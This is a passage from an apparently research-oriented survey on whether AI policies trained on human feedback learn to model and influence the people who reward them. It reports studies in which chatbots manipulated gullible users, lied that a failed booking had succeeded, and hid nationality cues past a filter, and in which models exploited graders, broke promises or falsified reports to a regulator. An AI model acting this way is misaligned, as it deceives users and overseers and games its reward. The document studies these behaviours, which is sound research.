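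If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The agent then learned by ordinary model-free training to maximise the predicted reward. With about 700 comparisons, it nearly matched training on the true reward in the robot tasks, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons.

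The network that predicts the contractors' choices is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, but it is separate from the policy. The contractors only state preferences, so the agent's actions in the game don't change them in a way that affects its later reward. The agent has to look far ahead only in the game, so any world model it learned would probably be of Atari or the robot's body.

The agent can still absorb people's tastes without any information about how people change. In the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score. The agent can also exploit gaps in the predictor without that information. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced very long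 rallies.

In the third set-up, the reward depends on a whole conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains why this might help. Raters usually want a chatbot to answer the question, but when it has too little information, asking for details may be better. A rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. According to the paper, this kind of training requires planning ahead, unlike training on single replies.

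The idea was tested with a teacher that guides a student through a topic, and training on whole conversations clearly beat training on single turns. However, both the student and the judge were language models. Any model of the student that the policy learned would be a model of how Google's Gemini plays a student. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats the user's goal as a hidden part of the environment, but it also uses a language model to simulate the user. Simulated people are probably more predictable than real ones, which would make them easier to model and the result less informative about people.

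Whether live engagement signals create strong pressure to model users depends on how designers use them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They then trained the chatbot's policy on that score together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

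The signal came from real users, but the policy trained on one reply at a time against a fixed reward model. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the signal partly because people who leave them are somewhat more likely to keep using the chatbot. They did not train on whether people came back, and they warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

Recommender systems can have a much longer horizon, because some train on the sum of a user's clicks over time. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up the points it loses by influencing someone. In their example, a system loses 100 points when it turns a user into a conspiracy theorist, then earns 100 points for each further conspiracy it shows, so its total becomes positive only at the third step. But a longer horizon can also capture delayed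 harms, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait's early clicks, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

OpenAI moved in the same direction after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If that satisfaction becomes part of the reward, the change should reduce flattery that users come to dislike, as in the two-turn example. It would also make it more useful for the policy to learn how its replies change people.

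Long-term effects on people can influence which model is released even when training scores each reply separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at ratings and usage patterns before deciding what to release. This favours models whose effects on people lead to more use, although no training step rewarded those effects. Kumar and Garrabrant call such pressure "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it weaker than pressure during training. That seems right here, since the company chooses among a few candidates, while training adjusts the weights repeatedly.

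### Rewarding foresight without outcomes

A policy can also learn to act with the future in mind without learning from the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training in which each action earns an immediate reward and an approval score, and later rewards don't count:

maximise r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is meant to stop agents from learning harmful multi-step strategies that people can't detect. The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

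In the flattery example, suppose the overseer believes that candour wins a person's trust half the time. The expected gain on the next turn is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the overseer adds 0.15 to the score for candour. Candour now scores 0.65 and flattery 0.6, so a policy that looks only one step ahead is candid. The overseer supplies the information about how people change. If the true probability were 0.1, the policy would still be candid, because nothing in its reward would correct the overseer's mistake.

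Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The theorem covers incentives to influence, not what a network represents, but if the person's later states can't affect the reward, training gives the policy no direct reason to learn how its actions lead to them.

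The policy may still have an indirect reason to model how people change. If the overseer judges well how replies affect people in very many situations, the policy might predict the approval score best by learning what the overseer knows. Its model would then be second-hand and limited to effects the overseer could foresee. The policy would also have a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't prevent a chatbot from flattering people in individual replies.

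The approval must also not depend on what actually happens after the action. In one experiment with MONA, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but with MONA it didn't. When the researchers instead based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary, the trained model again learned to influence its reader by hinting at nationality. That reader was another model, but it played the same role as a person whose later reactions count towards the reward.

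*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) has begun to test learned approval scores to find out how much dependence on outcomes MONA can tolerate. Agents trained with MONA will miss good strategies that no overseer would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

### How strong is the case for expecting one?

One reason to expect a model of the person is that a deployed chatbot meets far too many people and topics to store a response for each. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), simulated users were either children or experts, and several policies worked best for only one group. The benefit of telling people apart can be small, though. Suppose p is 0.6 for half the people in the flattery example and 0.1 for the other half. The best fixed opening earns an average of 1.205 over two turns, and a policy that knows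 each person's p earns 1.24. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models learned to single out manipulable users even when these made up only 2% of a simulated population.

Long conversations give an agent a stronger reason to model the person, because it has more time to benefit from knowing what changes them. With p at 0.5, the best policy earns 1.25 over two turns, barely more than the 1.2 for constant flattery. Over ten turns, it earns about 8.2, compared with 6 for constant flattery.

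Noise in the ratings makes this harder. If people give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with the ratings above as the probabilities of a thumbs up, it takes about 1,500 conversations with each opening before the two-turn difference of 0.05 is twice its standard error. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect that many, but the policy has to learn such differences for many kinds of people and topics at once. In Sokoban, by contrast, a push always has the same effect and the points are always correct.

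People are also harder to observe than boxes. Their moods change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and two people with the same goal may write quite different messages. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) notes that a policy could keep updating a belief about what type of user it is talking to, but adds a separate reward to encourage this. The ForageWorld agents similarly needed an extra training target before their position could be read from their activations. Ordinary reward may often be too weak a signal for agents to learn hidden facts, even when those facts would be useful.

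The theorem about general agents also doesn't settle whether human-reward training calls for a model of the person. It covers agents that do well at many different goals, whereas human-reward training usually has one objective, a high rating. Users ask a chatbot for many different things, but few of these requests are to put the user in a particular state of mind, and the reward rarely measures whether that happened.

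Simple shortcuts may be the most serious obstacle to learning a model of the person. Meta's users often left hearts at the end of a conversation, and when training gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The chatbot only had to learn that affectionate goodbyes attract hearts. As long as training keeps finding such tricks, it is less likely to produce anything more elaborate. But developers usually remove the tricks they notice, which may leave better knowledge of people as the remaining way to earn more reward.

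Any policy trained on human reward is likely to learn a good deal about what people approve of. It is much less certain to learn a model of how people change. Such a model is most likely where, as in the games where planning appeared, the reward covers long and varied interactions, the effects of actions are visible, and mistakes are hard to undo. For a chatbot, this would mean long interactions with many different people, whose reactions it can see and whose trust is hard to regain. Even then, the model would probably be partial. The DRC encodes how a push moves a box but apparently not whole future boards, and a chatbot might similarly encode only the changes in people that affect later ratings.

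### What language models already know about people

The Sokoban networks started with random weights, so anything they encoded about pushing boxes came from training on reward. OpenAI, by contrast, builds its chatbots from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, trains it further on examples of good replies, and only then uses reward. Much of the original text describes how people think, argue, take offence and change their minds. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world.

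If researchers find a model of the user inside a chatbot, they can't assume that reward put it there, because it may have been in the network before anyone rated a reply. Asking the chatbot to pursue many different goals, as the theorem's recovery procedure requires, wouldn't show where the user model came from, because the chatbot's choices would also draw on what it had learned from text.

Earlier learning also makes the precedent from games less relevant, because reward training doesn't have to build a model of people from scratch, which training on noisy ratings might never achieve. But it makes the precedent more worrying too, because getting the policy to use information the network already contains may take far less training. Myopic training doesn't remove that information either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour,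 since a model may have acquired other goals.

To isolate the effect of reward, researchers could compare the same network before and after reward training, or train copies of it on rewards that differ only in how far into the future they extend. They could also use simulated people who react in a way that no text describes, for example by becoming trusting whenever a reply mentions a certain colour. If the network encoded this rule, it must have learned it during reward training.

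Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random weights, but their environments contained no person who could change. The chatbots talk to people, but they were first pretrained on text. Recommender systems trained on long-run clicks may come closest to a clean test, since they interact with real users and need not be pretrained on text about people.

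## Testing for internal models of the people who give the reward

The tests researchers used on the Sokoban agents can also show whether a policy models the people who reward it. They are harder to use for this purpose because nobody can look up what a person believes, and because a chatbot learns a lot about people from text before it gets any reward. Researchers have now run most of these tests, but on different systems, and the strongest evidence is about automated graders rather than people.

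### How the tests would work on people

In the flattery example, the chatbot talks to people who are either neutral or trusting. Researchers first have to choose a fact about the person, here whether they trust the chatbot, and find out whether it is true in each conversation. They could ask each person privately, or use simulated people and set the answer themselves. If they let a language model guess from the conversation instead, a probe could score well by reproducing those guesses, even the wrong ones. They should also choose the fact in advance, to guard against chance matches.

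Next, they train a probe for that fact and compare it with a baseline that gets only the raw input. For a chatbot, the baseline could be a classifier that counts words. Trusting people may write "thanks" more often, so the classifier could identify them from that word alone. If the baseline identifies trusting people 80% of the time and the probe 82%, the network's activations add very little to what the text already shows.

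Even if the probe clearly beats the baseline, the information may have come from training on text, so the next step is to compare the network before and after reward training. A probe made for one version may fail on the other only because training has moved the information around, so the comparison needs a common measure. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides one by training a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, on the original model and all its later versions together. The method then tracks how active each feature is in each version. When the reward was for solving mathematical problems, the main change was that the model wrote more formatting, such as step breaks and markers around the answer. Human-reward training might similarly change a chatbot's tone without changing its information about people.

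An intervention tests whether the network uses the information it holds. Researchers would add the vector for "trusting" to the activations and check whether the replies change as predicted, with random vectors as a control. But if the chatbot writes warmly to trusting people, the vector may also encode warm wording, and adding it would make the replies warmer regardless of what the network represents about the person. The researchers should therefore predict a change that tone alone can't produce. If trusting people prefer candour, for example, adding the vector should make the chatbot point out a mistake that it would otherwise not have mentioned.

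A policy could pass all these tests by representing only the person's current state. Finding a world model of the person requires testing whether the network predicts how the person will react to different replies. Researchers could run the same conversation twice, ending once with a flattering reply and once with a candid one, and probe the network each time for whether the person will be trusting on the next turn. Only the candid reply can win a neutral person's trust. If the network encodes only the person's present mood, the probe's output will be the same both times.

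Someone who is happy now will probably still be happy a minute later, so present mood predicts later reactions fairly well. A good score on ordinary conversations is therefore not enough, and the test has to include replies that the policy wouldn't normally give. A model trained on text has also had a lot of practice at predicting what people write next, so it may predict reactions without using those predictions to choose its replies. To check this, researchers would have to change the predicted reaction and see whether the chatbot chooses a different reply.

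### Reward training and information about graders

Two studies from 2026 suggest that reward training strengthens a model's information about whatever gives the reward. Both concern language models trained partly on coding tasks, where a grader, usually a program or another language model, scores the work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, describes a search for "grader awareness" inside the network. The researchers took activations from 50 random points in each transcript and put them into words with a natural language autoencoder. This consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in text and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Another model then judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader.

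Such descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked them using vectors. To get each vector, they took the difference between the activations on the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and those on a version that added, for example, that a grader would judge the code's style. The activations matched these vectors more closely in transcripts that the first method had picked out than in others.

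Most of the descriptions only noted that a grader existed, but some were about how the grader would interpret the model's actions. The second kind came almost entirely from tasks that Anthropic had classed as high risk for "grader hacking", where a model can raise its score by exploiting a grader that is also a model. On these tasks, both kinds became more common during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also flagged more cases as training went on, but far fewer than the activations revealed.

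The researchers then steered the model's activations away from grader awareness and measured three habits: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common and the model earned less reward, especially with the vector that referred most specifically to exploiting a grader. The steering was weak enough to barely harm output quality, so general disruption is unlikely to explain these changes.

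Of these studies, this one comes closest to the full sequence, because it combines decoding, a comparison over training and an intervention. However, the researchers don't describe a baseline trained on the raw text, even though prompts for the tasks with the most grader awareness may look different from the others. When they rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the three habits and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the prompts must have affected the habits partly in some other way. The analysis also used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

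Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader, and looked only at its behaviour. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. If f is one of the two ways of writing code, they calculated

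gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with users. In some tests, the company's leadership or a fictional EU law replaced users.

The researchers had first tried documents that each covered only one authority, but this failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents describing only what EU law preferred. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and followed it. A chatbot could similarly follow a rater's taste because it infers that users share it. Tests involving human raters would therefore also need cases where the rater and the user prefer different things.

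Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed less, so a general improvement in acting on what the documents said could not alone explain the growth.

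In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't complete the task without the tool. The documents describe either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
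|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. Before it read any documents, the late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate as under the first belief, so nearly all of the gap between the two beliefs came from the documents about honesty.

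*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar effect in a test where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. It also gives a simpler example, in which someone asks a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data states that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

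These results are behavioural, but the method is stricter than most behavioural tests because it changes a specific belief in the model and checks for a specific change in its behaviour. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each time.

Neither study shows that a policy models people. An automated grader is much easier to model than a person, because its standards stay the same during a task and it has no trust or patience for the policy to affect. The models seem to encode that a grader exists and what it rewards. The counterpart for human raters would be information about what people approve of, which any policy trained on human reward probably learns anyway. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) had already looked for this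 kind of information, using probes to estimate the feedback signal implicit in a fine-tuned model's activations and comparing the estimates with the real feedback.

### Agents that learn about their partners

Agents that start from random weights avoid the problem of earlier learning from text. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used a model-free method to train small recurrent networks to play a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Each partner was a fixed program with its own speeds at preparing ingredients and serving. At every step, the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did. The agent got reward for delivering soup and, early in training, some extra reward for intermediate steps.

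Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent hadn't yet seen its partner work. Their accuracy then rose most for agents that had trained with many partners, less for agents that had trained with a single partner, and least for agents that had trained with many partners but could not choose their jobs. The researchers conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can influence what the partners do.

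That conclusion fits the argument that reward favours information an agent can act on, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Random numbers are a very easy baseline to beat, and the researchers did not train probes on the agent's raw observations for comparison. The probes could also partly read a new partner's speed from the agents with a single partner, which had never needed to tell partners apart, so some of the accuracy probably comes from the network accumulating what it sees. An agent that can choose its partner's job also leaves a clue in its own choices, because a partner that keeps getting the serving job is probably quick at serving.

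The agents adapted to their partners. When the researchers swapped the partner's two speeds halfway through an episode, soup production recovered, and the hidden states came to resemble those from episodes with the new kind of partner. In another experiment, the agents could sense only their own square and what they were holding, and never saw their partner. They still delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents with no memory. The researchers did not edit the activations, but they suggest moving one agent's final hidden state into another agent about to meet the same partner, which would be a good test of whether the agent uses what it has stored.

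*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash et al., 2018) had earlier tested whether agents encode where other agents are going. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A linear probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Probes on the raw observations were less accurate than probes on the hidden layer.

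In an early version of this test, a high score could be misleading because the agents tended to go to particular landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without any information from the network. Matiisen and colleagues removed the problem by shuffling the agents' roles between episodes.

The agents' favourite landmarks also show that agents can work well together without any model of each other. The researchers paired a trained agent with two programs that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free one was agent 3's favourite, but in only 2% when it was landmark 2. The agent had learned where to go with its usual teammates and hardly adapted to teammates that behaved differently.

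Even after the shuffling, the probes may have found something simple. The network had no memory, so it had to infer the other agents' destinations from all the agents' current positions around the landmarks. Guessing the landmark nearest to each agent would often be right, and a linear probe on the coordinates can't easily calculate which one that is. Like the partner speed result in Overcooked, this is good evidence of a state representation, but nobody tested whether an agent predicts how others will respond to its actions.

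### What chatbots encode about their users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that uses a chatbot's activations to show its internal estimates of attributes such as the user's age, gender and education. One version also lets people change these estimates. Every attribute starts as unknown and is updated as the conversation goes on.

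Because real people took part, the researchers could compare the estimates with the participants' actual attributes. Accuracy rose steadily for men but improved less for women, and the system often got women's gender and education wrong. A chatbot's internal model of its user may therefore be consistently wrong for some groups.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, looked for representations of what the user wants from the conversation, which is closer to what earns approval. They asked language models to score each user's message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user seeks validation or information, and trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. On the larger model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for whether the user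 seeks emotional support.

Adding the probe vectors changed the replies, mostly as predicted. Strengthening the model's assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made the replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Contrary to the prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the model hedge more. The effects on answers to factual questions were small and noisy.

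Steering the assumptions reduced flattery about as well as steering flattery directly, but lowered the overall quality of the replies much less, as judged by a reward model. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the user's message leads the model to make the assumptions, which then lead to flattery. They acknowledge that the steering vectors might instead capture related features of the language.

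The main weakness is that the labels came from language models and not from the users. The probes show what a model would write about a user, which may differ from what the user wants. Adding "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to a message raised the scores of the matching probe, but this would also happen if the probe only recognised the words.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models' assumptions come from text rather than reward, and that the models learned from conversations between people without adjusting to what people want from an AI system. They showed people messages worded to seek reassurance. When the message was addressed to another person, 94% of answers named emotional support or encouragement as the main thing wanted, compared with 58% when it was addressed to an AI system. The researchers did not run the same probes on a model before reward training, so reward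 may have strengthened the assumptions.

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) measured how much models rely on a user's claims relative to a document's. A ratio above 1 means that the model leans towards the user. From the original models to the finished chatbots, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 family. This gives some reason not to assume that training on people's approval always makes models defer to users. However, post-training includes much more than reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward.

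Language models can also plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. The model was planning its own text by choosing a last word and writing towards it. It may well have learned this from predicting verse, and nothing links it to human reward. A plan about a person would have to involve what that person will write or do next.

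### Training on users' approval

Williams and Carroll trained chatbots on the approval of users simulated by other language models, and the chatbots' behaviour changed markedly. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model to write more like those with especially good ratings and less like those with especially bad ones.

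In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or violence. The researchers described a minority of users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. As an illustration, the researchers gave it two prompts that differed only in the user's character, and it gave harmful encouragement only to the gullible user.

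Training on ratings therefore made the chatbot's behaviour depend on a fact about the person. But the prompt described the user, so a baseline on the raw text would have found the gullible users easily. The effect persisted when the prompts no longer called these users gullible, though other cues could still identify them. The researchers did not probe the activations, and the chatbot may have learned only to link certain descriptions with certain replies.

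Other settings came closer to testing whether the chatbot anticipates reactions. In one, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it instead learned to talk users out of booking.

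A chatbot that predicted people's reactions would behave like this, but so would one that had kept the replies that led to good ratings. The conversations lasted at most two turns, which left little for the chatbot to anticipate. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbots were not significantly more harmful. Their results therefore don't show whether a longer horizon produces better models of people.

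The chatbot's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate users, but almost always claimed to be acting for their good. Williams and Carroll warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

Standard tests would not have detected the chatbot's targeting of gullible users. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. A test can detect a policy that treats one kind of person differently only if it includes that kind of person.

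The best-known case with real users is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, although some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

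This shows that human ratings can help change a chatbot's behaviour in ways its developer didn't want. We can learn little from it about models of people, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no evidence from inside the network. A chatbot also doesn't need to distinguish one user from another to flatter everyone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory feature, which uses information about a user from earlier conversations, sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

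### Tests that remain to be done

The studies covered different parts of the sequence:

| Study | Information about others | Change with reward training | Intervention | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a grader will score the work | Increased | Activations | Internal |
| Højmark and colleagues | What the grader rewards | Model followed it more | Documents about the grader | Behavioural |
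| Mon-Williams and colleagues | A partner's speed | Compared only between kinds of training | None on activations | Internal |
| Matiisen and colleagues | Where other agents will go | Not compared | None on activations | Internal |
| Cheng and colleagues | What the user wants | Not compared | Activations | Internal |
| Williams and Carroll | Whether the user is gullible | Targeting appeared | User's description | Behavioural |
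| OpenAI | None identified | Flattery increased | None | Behavioural |

No study seems to have run the full sequence of tests on a single system, or to have looked for a model of people inside a policy trained from scratch on human reward alone. The biggest gap is the test of anticipation. None of these studies decoded a person's next reaction from the activations, showed that the decoded reaction depended on the policy's reply, and then changed that representation to see whether the policy would choose a different reply.

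Researchers could start with the Overcooked experiment. They could have the partner rate the agent after every soup, use these ratings as the only reward, and make the partner's mood depend on how the agent had treated it. They would know the partner's mood at every step and could decide how each action changes it. The network would have learned nothing from text. The researchers could also compare agents that earn reward over a whole episode with myopic ones. They could then repeat the tests with human partners, whose moods don't follow rules set by the researchers.
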